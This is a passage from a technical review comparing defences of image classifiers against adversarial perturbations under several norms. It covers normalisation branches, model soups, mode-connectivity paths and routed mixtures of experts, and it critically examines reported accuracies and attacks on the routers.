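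The drop from 69.5% to 41.8% is consistent with the multi-domain hypothesis, since a network without an ℓ2 branch should do poorly on ℓ2 images if they form their own domain. But a network with a single branch for all images handled them without ℓ2 training, so the images themselves can't fully explain the drop.

The gates may be partly responsible. An ℓ2 perturbation at this budget can be as small as two brightness levels per value, so the gates may misclassify many ℓ2-attacked images as clean. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the branch for clean images had almost no robustness. Switching to a hard gate left accuracy on ℓ2 about the same, at 40.2%. Liu and colleagues don't report which branches the gates chose for the missing norm. Manually sending the same images through the ℓ∞ branch would show whether the network lacks a suitable branch or the gates fail to select it.

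### Training on the two extreme norms

Croce and Hein left out ℓ2 on purpose. The convex-hull argument had suggested to them that a network resistant to ℓ1 and ℓ∞ would mostly resist ℓ2 as well, so their extreme-norm adversarial training (E-AT) attacks each mini-batch under either ℓ1 or ℓ∞. Simple alternation works when training from scratch. When they briefly retrain an existing network, they choose the norm at random, with probabilities

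$$\Pr(\ell_p)=\frac{e_p}{e_1+e_\infty},\qquad p\in\{1,\infty\},$$

where $e_p$ is the network's recent error rate under that attack. The weaker side therefore gets more practice.

The best control for E-AT is stochastic adversarial training (SAT), which also uses one attack per mini-batch but chooses it from all three norms. The networks in this table are PreActResNet-18s trained from scratch on CIFAR-10.

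| Method | Norms in training | ℓ1 (%) | ℓ2 (%) | ℓ∞ (%) | Union (%) | Clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | 54.0 | 68.0 | 40.7 | 40.4 | 83.9 |
| E-AT | ℓ1, ℓ∞ | 53.0 | 66.4 | 43.0 | 42.4 | 81.9 |

Leaving out ℓ2 lowered ℓ2 accuracy by 1.6 points and raised union accuracy by two points. On ImageNet, leaving out ℓ2 didn't lower ℓ2 accuracy. When Croce and Hein retrained an ℓ∞-robust ResNet-50 for one pass through the data, its accuracy under ℓ2 attacks rose from 17.7% to 41.1% with E-AT, which leaves out ℓ2, and to 38.8% with SAT, which includes it.

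The 66.4% and the gated network's 41.8% are not directly comparable, because Croce and Hein used a much larger network and the stronger APGD attack. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets are the same, and the ℓ∞ budgets are nearly so. Comparing the losses from leaving ℓ2 out of training is fairer: 1.6 points with one branch and 27.7 with gates. The smaller loss is more impressive because it came under the stronger attack. Network size probably doesn't explain the difference, because Liu and colleagues' one-branch ResNet-20 was as small as their gated one and resisted ℓ2 without training on it.

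ℓ2 is an easy norm to leave out, since it lies between the other two. Croce and Hein also tried eight attacks that none of the three norms describes, on WideResNet-28-10s. Some changed a few pixels, a patch or the border of the image, and others added adversarially chosen fog, snow or distortion. E-AT averaged 40.4% over the eight and had a union accuracy of 15.9%. The best network trained on a single norm managed 34.9% and 8.6%, and SAT managed 38.9% and 13.8%.

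Training on several norms helped somewhat with unfamiliar attacks, and including ℓ2 brought no extra benefit. But E-AT did worse than the undefended network in adversarial fog, with 34.8% accuracy compared with 47.3%. Wang and colleagues' 2026 results for fog, blur and similar distortions were similarly mixed.

### One branch for each family of attacks

No system can have a branch for every possible attack, so Lo and Patel gave each family of attacks a branch and hoped that new attacks would resemble a known family. Their system, MultiBN, recognises human actions in short videos with frames of 112 × 112 pixels. They used four attacks, two from each of two families.

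| Family | Attack in training | New attack, used only in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-bounded | PGD, which changes each value by up to 4 levels out of 255 | Salt-and-pepper, which changes 100 scattered pixels per frame without limit |
| Physically realisable | A 30 × 30 rectangle placed on each frame | A border 10 pixels wide around each frame |

The second family consists of digital versions of attacks that someone could carry out with a sticker or a printed frame. The network's third and final branch is for clean videos.

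The selection module works differently from the gates in Gated Batch Normalization. It is a separate, smaller video network that examines the input itself and produces one set of three weights for all the layers. Lo and Patel compute the weights with the Gumbel-Softmax function,

$$\rho_i=\frac{\exp\big((\log\pi_i+G_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{3}\exp\big((\log\pi_j+G_j)/\tau\big)},$$

where $\pi_i$ is the module's score for family i, $G_i$ is random noise and τ controls how decisive the choice is. The formula approximates drawing a single branch at random, but unlike a real draw it has a gradient, so the selection module and the classifier can train together.

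Lo and Patel first chose the branches by hand. Here is how each branch performed on each kind of input from UCF-101, a collection of 13,320 videos.

| Branch | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | Rectangle (%) | Salt-and-pepper, new (%) | Border, new (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 83.7 | 21.3 | 13.5 | 23.8 | 5.9 |
| Norm-bounded | 79.0 | 46.4 | 7.7 | 60.4 | 1.9 |
| Physically realisable | 83.0 | 23.5 | 65.6 | 26.6 | 57.0 |

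Accuracy against each new attack was highest in the branch for that attack's family, as Lo and Patel had hoped. Choosing the wrong branch can greatly reduce accuracy. Against the border attack, accuracy was 57.0% in one branch and 1.9% in another.

Robustness can transfer unevenly between attacks in the same family. A network trained only on rectangles kept 54.0% accuracy under the border attack, but one trained only on borders kept 3.9% under rectangles. Training on PGD also protected against salt-and-pepper better than training on salt-and-pepper protected against PGD. Putting two attacks in one family therefore doesn't mean that training on either will protect against both, and Lo and Patel's choice of training attacks was as important as their grouping.

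The complete system, with automatic selection, had a union accuracy of 34.8% over clean videos and all four attacks, compared with 17.3% for AVG, the best one-branch method. The table compares the system with the best one-branch method in each test. The system did better on one of the two new attacks and worse on the other.

| Data and network | Border: best one-branch (%) | Border: MultiBN (%) | Salt-and-pepper: best one-branch (%) | Salt-and-pepper: MultiBN (%) |
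|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101, 3D ResNeXt-101 | 18.5 | 44.3 | 56.0 | 53.7 |
| UCF-101, 3D Wide ResNet-50 | 3.5 | 48.1 | 61.1 | 56.7 |
| HMDB-51, 3D ResNeXt-101 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 31.2 | 29.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 60.5 | 66.7 | 73.6 | 60.9 |

MultiBN was always best against the new border attack but never best against salt-and-pepper. Separation seems to help when the families are as different as faint noise and an opaque patch. It brings no such benefit against a new attack within the norm-bounded family, which the multi-domain hypothesis divides further. On HMDB-51, a smaller video collection, the system's union accuracy was only 5.0%.

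Accuracy was also lower when the selection module chose the branches than when they were chosen by hand. It fell from 83.7% to 74.2% on clean UCF-101 videos and from 57.0% to 44.3% under the border attack.

Lo and Patel ran the kind of joint attack missing from Liu and colleagues' tests. They added the selection module's loss, multiplied by a constant λ, to the loss that the attack maximises, and tried a range of values for λ. The ordinary attack, with λ = 0, was the strongest. This is encouraging, but their attacks take only five steps by default, and the added loss rises with any wrong selection, so it doesn't steer the input towards a chosen branch. An attacker would gain a lot by sending border attacks to the norm-bounded branch, so a longer attack aimed at that branch would be a much harder test.

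### Training for what the attacks share

Other researchers accept that different attacks are different domains, but they train one network to behave similarly in all of them rather than giving each domain its own parameters. They hope that the similarity will extend to new attacks.

Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues, in *Adversarial Feature Desensitization* (2021), start from a bound in domain adaptation theory:

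$$e_{\text{attacked}}\;\le\;e_{\text{clean}}+\tfrac12\,d(Z,Z')+c.$$

The left side is the classifier's error rate on attacked images, and $e_{\text{clean}}$ is its error rate on clean images. Z and Z′ are the distributions of the network's features for the two kinds of image, and d measures how well a discriminator can tell them apart. The term c doesn't depend on the classifier. If the network keeps its clean error low and makes the features indistinguishable, only c is left.

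In each training step, the network learns to classify clean images, a discriminator learns to tell clean features from attacked ones, and the network then changes its features to fool the discriminator. The discriminator does much the same job as the gate in Gated Batch Normalization. That method uses the gate's prediction to choose a branch, while this one trains the network until the discriminator is no more accurate than chance.

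The term c can be large even when the distance between the input distributions is zero. In Tramèr and Boneh's toy model, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks produce identical distributions of inputs, yet no classifier does well on both. Bashivan and colleagues reduce this risk by also giving the discriminator the correct label, so that it compares features within each class.

They trained ResNet-18s on ℓ∞ attacks alone and tested them against other attack types over a wide range of budgets. Each score below is the area under the curve of accuracy against budget on CIFAR-10, scaled so that the maximum is 1.

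| Training | ℓ∞ PGD | ℓ2 PGD | ℓ1 PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| TRADES | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Feature desensitisation | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

The gains on the unseen norms are large, but the AutoAttack results cast doubt on them. At the ℓ∞ training budget, the desensitised network's accuracy was 59.4% under PGD but 37.3% under AutoAttack, a drop of 22 points. TRADES dropped by only ten points, from 53.3% to 43.5%. PGD evidently misses many of the desensitised network's errors under ℓ∞, and it may miss as many under ℓ1 and ℓ2. The gains were also much smaller on harder datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, the desensitised network's ℓ2 score was 0.04, compared with 0.03 for each of the other two methods.

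Bashivan and colleagues also used the discriminator they had trained on ℓ∞ attacks to estimate d for other attacks, including ℓ1 and ℓ2. The larger the estimate, the more accuracy the network lost under that attack. A discriminator trained only on ℓ∞ attacks could therefore detect something they share with attacks in the other norms, at least in this network's features.

*Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* applies a different method, risk extrapolation (REx), which equalises the losses on different attacks and leaves the features free to differ. It adds a penalty to the AVG recipe:

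$$L_{\text{REx}}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}L_k+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(L_1,\dots,L_K),$$

where $L_k$ is the average loss on the k-th kind of input and β is usually 10. Suppose the losses on three kinds are 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Their mean is 1.0 and their variance about 0.17, so the total is 2.7. If all three were 1.2, the total would be 1.2. The penalty favours the second case even though the average loss is higher, which is why REx tends to give up some accuracy on clean images and weak attacks.

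The researchers trained ResNet-18s on clean CIFAR-10 images and three attacks: ℓ∞ PGD, ℓ∞ DeepFool, and the Carlini & Wagner attack, which searches for a small ℓ2 change but has no fixed budget. The column for new bounded attacks gives the union accuracy over ℓ∞ and ℓ2 AutoAttack and stronger settings of PGD and DeepFool. The last two columns are for attacks that recolour or warp the image.

| Training | Clean (%) | New bounded attacks (%) | Recolouring (%) | Warping (%) |
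|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ PGD only | 80.8 | 28.9 | 50.5 | 12.1 |
| AVG | 80.0 | 16.9 | 24.5 | 4.0 |
| AVG with REx | 76.8 | 27.9 | 63.5 | 31.8 |
| MSD | 78.6 | 27.4 | 56.0 | 17.6 |
| MSD with REx | 77.4 | 30.3 | 58.2 | 22.7 |

REx greatly improves AVG, but against the new bounded attacks it mostly recovers robustness that AVG had lost. Plain ℓ∞ training does as well without using several domains. The paper's main result, a rise from 16.9% to 23.5% over all the attacks, depends heavily on the Carlini & Wagner attack, which the REx network had trained on and the ℓ∞ network had not. On MNIST, the corresponding rise was from 3.4% to 25.9%, but clean accuracy fell by nine points.

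Recolouring and warping are a better test of generalisation because no network had trained on anything like them. AVG with REx beat ℓ∞ training by 13 points on recolouring and almost 20 on warping. But on CIFAR-10 images with ordinary corruptions such as noise and blur, the ℓ∞-trained network did better, averaging 52.3% against 48.2% for AVG with REx.

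## Merging or routing between networks trained on different norms

Normalisation layers hold only a small share of a network's parameters. If perturbation types need separate treatment, a defender could go further and train a whole network for each norm. The defender then has to combine the networks, either by merging their weights or by sending each image to the network that suits it.

### Averaging the weights

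Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks usually produces a network that performs poorly, because the two may have the same filter in different positions. If one network has a vertical-edge filter first and a horizontal-edge filter second, and the other has them in reverse order, the average contains two identical filters, each half vertical and half horizontal.

Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, avoided this by giving the networks a common starting point. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 against one norm, made copies, and trained each copy for ten more epochs against a different norm. Starting from an ℓ∞-robust network, the merged weights are

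$$\theta_{\text{soup}}=w_\infty\,\theta_\infty+w_2\,\theta_{\infty\to2}+w_1\,\theta_{\infty\to1},\qquad w_\infty+w_2+w_1=1.$$

The merged network is called a model soup. It is an ordinary network with one set of normalisation layers for all inputs, so nobody has to guess an image's perturbation type.

Robustness changes smoothly with the proportions of the mixture. As the share of the ℓ1 network grows, accuracy rises under ℓ1 attacks and falls under ℓ∞ attacks. When ℓ2 is paired with either of the other norms, some mixtures are more robust than the specialist on the norm it was trained on. Among mixtures of all three networks, a mixture again had the highest ℓ2 accuracy, beating the network trained last on ℓ2. The mixture with the best union accuracy did not include the ℓ2 network.

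That best soup had a union accuracy of 42.0%. Ten epochs of MAX training on all the attacks together, starting from a network robust to one norm, gave 47.2%, about five points more. The gap is mainly in the pair ℓ1 and ℓ∞, where joint training clearly beat the soups. For the other two pairs, the soups did about as well.

Networks trained on different distributions can also be merged, so this is only weak evidence against separate domains. Croce and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned an ImageNet network on several other image collections, then interpolated between the original and the fine-tuned weights. The resulting networks did well on all the collections. Merging therefore shows that the solutions are compatible, at least when they share a starting point, but reveals little about how far apart the inputs are.

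The soups do count against the more practical claim that each norm needs its own parameters at test time. Both the soup and the MAX network use a single set of weights, and the MAX network, which never separated the norms, performs better. The results also fit the view that the norms are conflicting tasks, with ℓ1 and ℓ∞ in conflict and ℓ2 hardly involved.

### A path between two networks

A soup of two networks lies on the straight line between them in the space of weights. Mode connectivity is the finding that a curve can often do better: two trained networks that have poor networks directly between them may still be joined by a bent path along which the loss stays low. Wang, Li and Liu (2023), in *Robust Mode Connectivity-Oriented Adversarial Defense*, looked for such a path between networks trained on different norms. They used the curve

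$$\phi(t)=(1-t)^2\,\theta_1+2t(1-t)\,\theta_{\text{bend}}+t^2\,\theta_2,\qquad 0\le t\le1,$$

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two fixed networks and training adjusts only θ_bend. Each value of t gives a complete network. At t = 0.5 it consists of a quarter of each endpoint and half of the bend.

They first trained the bend on clean images, with an ℓ∞-robust network at one end and an ℓ2-robust one at the other. The networks along the path had low accuracy under both attacks. Training on clean images doesn't optimize for robustness, so this result is weak evidence of a barrier between two domains. When they drew a random t for each mini-batch and trained the bend on MSD attacks instead, the path contained networks that were robust to attacks in both norms. The best of them kept at least 48.2% accuracy under either PGD attack. Paths between ℓ1-robust and ℓ∞-robust networks worked too.

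A good network in the middle of the path is weaker evidence of a connection than it seems. The bend has as many parameters as a full network, so training can place the midpoint anywhere. To make it equal some target network θ*, for example, the bend only has to be

$$\theta_{\text{bend}}=2\theta^*-\tfrac12(\theta_1+\theta_2).$$

A path with a robust midpoint could therefore just be an unusual form of MSD training. High robustness along the whole curve would be more informative, but these curves are robust only in some regions and have weak resistance to the other norm near the ends.

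Wang and colleagues' method scores only moderately better than MSD. With a second round of path-finding and all three norms, it reached a union accuracy of 41.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 38.4% for MSD, in tests that used only PGD. It trains five networks and three curves for 50 epochs each, or 400 epochs in all, while MSD trained for 200.

*Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-Lp Attacks* (Wang, Li and Hero, 2024) later introduced efficient robust mode connectivity (ERMC), a version that needs less compute. Its second endpoint is a copy of the ℓ∞ network after ten epochs of ℓ1 training. ERMC leaves ℓ2 out of training for the same convex-hull reason as E-AT. The table gives its results for a PreResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞, 1 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1.

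| Method | Clean (%) | ℓ∞ AutoAttack (%) | ℓ2 AutoAttack (%) | ℓ1 AutoAttack (%) | Union, PGD only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSD | 81.4 | 37.9 | 45.9 | 45.3 | 38.4 |
| E-AT | 79.3 | 41.4 | 46.5 | 47.8 | 41.1 |
| ERMC, one network from the path | 82.7 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 44.0 | 41.9 |
| ERMC, five networks from the path | 79.4 | 49.3 | 50.6 | 52.4 | 51.4 |

A single network from the path beats E-AT by less than a percentage point on union accuracy. The large gain comes from averaging the outputs of five networks, which takes five times the computation, and the table has no ensemble of E-AT networks for comparison. The figures also need some caution, because both papers list an ℓ∞-trained network with 16.6% accuracy under ℓ1 PGD and 21.9% union accuracy over the three PGD attacks. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, since union accuracy can't be higher than accuracy under any single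 attack.

### Classifying the attack before the image

Routing keeps the specialised networks separate and chooses between them for each input. In PROTECTOR, a system by Maini and colleagues, one network predicts the input's perturbation type, and then a second network, adversarially trained against that type, classifies the image. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, PROTECTOR beat earlier defences based on adversarial training by over 5% on the union of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. Maini and colleagues also report large gains when the attacks include spatial changes and recolouring.

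The type of attack is hard to identify from the attacked image alone. *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* (2021) compared two ResNet-18s that classified images by the attack used on them. The one given both the attacked image and the perturbation did far better than the one given only the image. A defender never has the perturbation, so the paper also trained a network to estimate it.

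The obvious worry is an attacker who fools the type classifier. Write r(x) for the specialist that the system picks for an input x, and f_j for specialist j. The system withstands every attack on an image with label y only if

$$f_j(x+\delta)=y\quad\text{for every } j \text{ and every permitted } \delta \text{ with } r(x+\delta)=j.$$

If the attacker could steer any perturbation to any specialist, the system would be no more robust than its weakest specialist is against all the attacks together. The weakest specialist in Croce and Hein's tests would have been the ℓ∞-trained network, which had almost no resistance to ℓ1 attacks. A single network trained on several norms is much more robust to the combined attacks.

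Maini and colleagues argue that the attacker can't steer the routing so freely, and for a simplified setting they prove a trade-off between fooling the type classifier and fooling the specialist. The CIFAR-10 budgets show why this is plausible. Suppose an ℓ1 attacker wants the ℓ∞ specialist to handle the image, and disguises the attack by never changing a value by more than 8/255. With a budget of 12, the attacker can change 382 values by that much. But every such perturbation is also a permitted ℓ∞ attack, which the ℓ∞ specialist has learned to resist, so a better disguise makes the attack less harmful.

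The argument depends on the type classifier correctly judging whether an attack is ℓ∞, but a trained classifier has adversarial examples of its own. The attacker could use 9 of the 12 units on a few large changes that hurt the ℓ∞ specialist, and the other 3 on a faint pattern meant only to mislead the type classifier. A proof in a simplified setting can't rule this out for deep networks, and Liu and colleagues misled their gates with small perturbations. The trade-off probably makes attacks harder, but how much harder has to be measured by experiment.

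### Robust CurveMoE

The most recent design, from *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), combines the path with routing. It is a mixture of experts, a network in which some layers have several versions, called experts, and a small router picks one for each input. Zhang and Wang describe it as the first defence for such networks against several norms, although *Mixture of Robust Experts (MoRE)* (2021) had already combined robust experts to handle several kinds of perturbation.

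1. Train one network against ℓ1 attacks and another against ℓ∞ attacks.
2. Train a curve between them on MSD attacks in all three norms.
3. Measure the accuracy of networks at regular points along the curve, on clean images and under each norm.
4. Discard every network whose worst accuracy across the three norms is more than two points below the best such figure on the curve.
5. From the rest, pick the four networks that do best on clean images, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.
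6. Find the three layers whose weights matter most for the adversarial losses, judged by the size of their gradients. In each, install the versions from the four chosen networks as experts, with a router of its own.
7. Take all other layers from one network on the curve, the one whose weights are closest on average to the four specialists.
8. Train the experts and routers on clean images and MSD attacks, and leave the shared layers fixed.

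To save time in the second step, they update only the 30% of the bend's parameters with the largest squared gradients at the start. This cut curve training time by 36% and lowered ℓ∞ accuracy only from 16.8% to 16.4%. Updating a random 30% instead lowered it to 12.4%.

Unlike the gate in Gated Batch Normalization, the routers are trained only on the classification loss, without labels for which attack produced an image. Each router also selects an expert independently, so one image can use the ℓ1 expert in one layer and the clean expert in the next, which gives 64 possible combinations. The experts' names describe where their weights came from, but an expert may no longer specialise in the norm it is named after, because every expert can receive any kind of input in the last round of training.

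Zhang and Wang tested a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 and a small vision transformer, ViT-Tiny, on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. In the transformer, the experts replace the blocks that process each token separately. They attacked the models with AutoAttack, using ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets of 12, 0.5 and 8/255 on CIFAR-100 and 75, 2 and 4/255 on ImageNet-100.

| Dataset | Method | Clean (%) | ℓ1 (%) | ℓ2 (%) | ℓ∞ (%) | Union (%) |
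|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | MSD | 54.7 | 24.9 | 33.2 | 17.6 | 15.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | ERMC | 55.7 | 17.4 | 35.9 | 18.3 | 15.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Robust CurveMoE | 58.3 | 28.4 | 36.5 | 19.7 | 18.2 |
| ImageNet-100 | MSD | 69.9 | 62.1 | 49.8 | 38.2 | 35.8 |
| ImageNet-100 | ERMC | 67.2 | 42.2 | 50.7 | 40.5 | 37.5 |
| ImageNet-100 | Robust CurveMoE | 73.6 | 67.6 | 54.3 | 42.0 | 39.7 |

Robust CurveMoE scores highest in every column, with a lead of a little over two points on union accuracy. Its union accuracy rose to 19.5% and 42.9% with experts in five layers instead of three, then fell slightly with seven. Like the results from Rebuffi and colleagues' adapters, the gain in the transformer suggests that the benefit comes from separate parameters rather than cleaner batch statistics.

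The gain is less clearly due to routing by norm. The only baselines are MSD and ERMC, not E-AT or RAMP. Robust CurveMoE also trains further on clean and attacked images after the curve is finished, for 50 epochs on CIFAR-100. One natural control would give the best single network on the curve the same extra training. Another would start all four experts from that network. If either came close to 18.2%, the norm-specific experts would have contributed little.

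### What happens when someone attacks the routers

The rule in the fourth step is the most revealing part of the design. With reliable routers, it wouldn't matter how an ℓ1 expert copes with ℓ∞ attacks, because it would never see one, and the best choice would be the strongest specialist for each norm. Zhang and Wang exclude lopsided specialists because they expect an attacker to send an ℓ∞ attack to the ℓ1 expert on purpose. In symbols, a network at position t on the curve is eligible only if

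$$\min_{p}A_p(t)\;\ge\;\max_{t'}\min_{p}A_p(t')-\tau,$$

where A_p(t) is its accuracy under norm p and τ is the tolerance, normally two points. The rule limits the damage from misrouting by limiting how much the experts may differ. At zero tolerance, barring ties, only one network would remain and all four experts would start out identical.

They tested the rule with the kind of joint attack that Liu and colleagues never ran on their gates. The attacker stays within the ℓ∞ budget and maximises

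$$L_{\text{expert}}+0.8\,L_{\text{route}},$$

where the first term grows as the ℓ1 expert gets the image wrong and the second rewards the routers for choosing that expert. The table compares ordinary ℓ∞ AutoAttack with this targeted attack at three tolerances.

| Dataset | Tolerance (points) | ℓ∞ AutoAttack (%) | Attack through the ℓ1 expert (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 19.7 | 14.6 |
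| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 21.5 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 22.3 | 9.7 |
| ImageNet-100 | 2 | 42.0 | 38.2 |
| ImageNet-100 | 5 | 42.9 | 31.8 |
| ImageNet-100 | 10 | 47.5 | 15.7 |

Loosening the rule improves the network's AutoAttack results but makes it much less robust. On ImageNet-100, a tolerance of ten points raises ℓ∞ accuracy by more than five points under AutoAttack but lowers it by more than 22 points under the targeted test. Anyone who relied on AutoAttack alone would therefore choose the most fragile version.

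The targeted attack also weakens the main results, even at the strict setting. Its perturbations are permitted ℓ∞ attacks, so they belong in the union. If the last column gives the accuracy of the whole network, which is the natural reading, the true union accuracy is at most 14.6% on CIFAR-100 and 38.2% on ImageNet-100, not 18.2% and 39.7%. On CIFAR-100 that is below both baselines. On ImageNet-100 the lead over ERMC shrinks to 0.7 points, less than the variation that Zhang and Wang report for ERMC. The baselines were tested only against AutoAttack, and a better attack might lower their scores too, but they have no routers for it to exploit.

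This is probably not the worst case. The experiment tests only an ℓ∞ attack aimed at the ℓ1 expert, with one weighting of the two terms. In Croce and Hein's tests, the opposite mismatch, an ℓ1 attack on an ℓ∞-trained network, was much more damaging. The next thing to try would be an ℓ1 attack aimed at the ℓ∞ expert, or any attack aimed at the clean expert.

### When someone supplies the domain

UNIFY, a system by Tareen and Yuan, shows how well separation can work without this problem. It handles five image datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The datasets share the convolutional layers, but each has its own normalisation layers and output layer. In both training and use, every image comes with a dataset identifier that selects the layers for its dataset. These are the accuracies for a ResNet-34 without attacks.

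| Network | MNIST (%) | Fashion-MNIST (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Tiny-ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate networks | 99.6 | 94.5 | 95.7 | 78.8 | 67.1 |
| One network, five branches | 99.5 | 94.8 | 96.1 | 80.3 | 67.7 |
| One network, one branch | 91.6 | 87.4 | 92.3 | 71.4 | 46.2 |

The five-branch network matches or beats the separate networks on most datasets and uses about a fifth of the memory. Sharing one branch hurts performance on every dataset, by far the most on Tiny-ImageNet. These results seem to strongly support separate normalisation for datasets this different.

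Part of the loss may instead come from a mismatch in normalisation between training and testing. Tareen and Yuan's training procedure draws each mini-batch from a single dataset. If the one-branch network was trained the same way, it normalised each dataset with that dataset's own statistics during training, but with a running average over all five in testing. The same kind of mismatch ruined Wu and Johnson's detector. Like Xie and Yuille's comparison, this one doesn't separate the effect of the statistics from that of γ and β.

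Croce and colleagues found a similar benefit from knowing the domain. They mixed the weights of four transformers, one tuned on clean images and three robust to different norms, into "soups". They then used about 1,000 labelled images from each of eight datasets, ImageNet and seven variants of it, to search for the best proportions. A separate soup for each dataset averaged 64.2% accuracy, and the best single soup for all eight averaged 59.5%. On images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, the separate soup scored 67.0% and the single soup 38.5%. Around 100 labelled images were enough to find good proportions.

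In both cases a trusted source identifies the domain, such as an operator who knows which application an image came from, so changing the image's pixels can't change the branch. It then doesn't matter if each specialist is weak outside its own domain. The perturbation type is never known this way, because the attacker chooses it and has every reason to hide it. The defender has to infer it from pixels the attacker controls, so each specialist has to be robust to any perturbation the attacker can get routed to it. UNIFY's results are therefore good evidence that separate branches work for known datasets, but very little evidence that a gate between norms would work.

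The same weakness appears in systems unrelated to norms. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, studied systems that assign each query to a main model or one of several experts, and found that small input perturbations can misroute queries or overload an expert. Tareen and Yuan list automatic switching between datasets as future work. Telling a handwritten digit from a photograph should be easy without an attacker, but an attacker could target a switch that reads the image in the same way as a router between norms.
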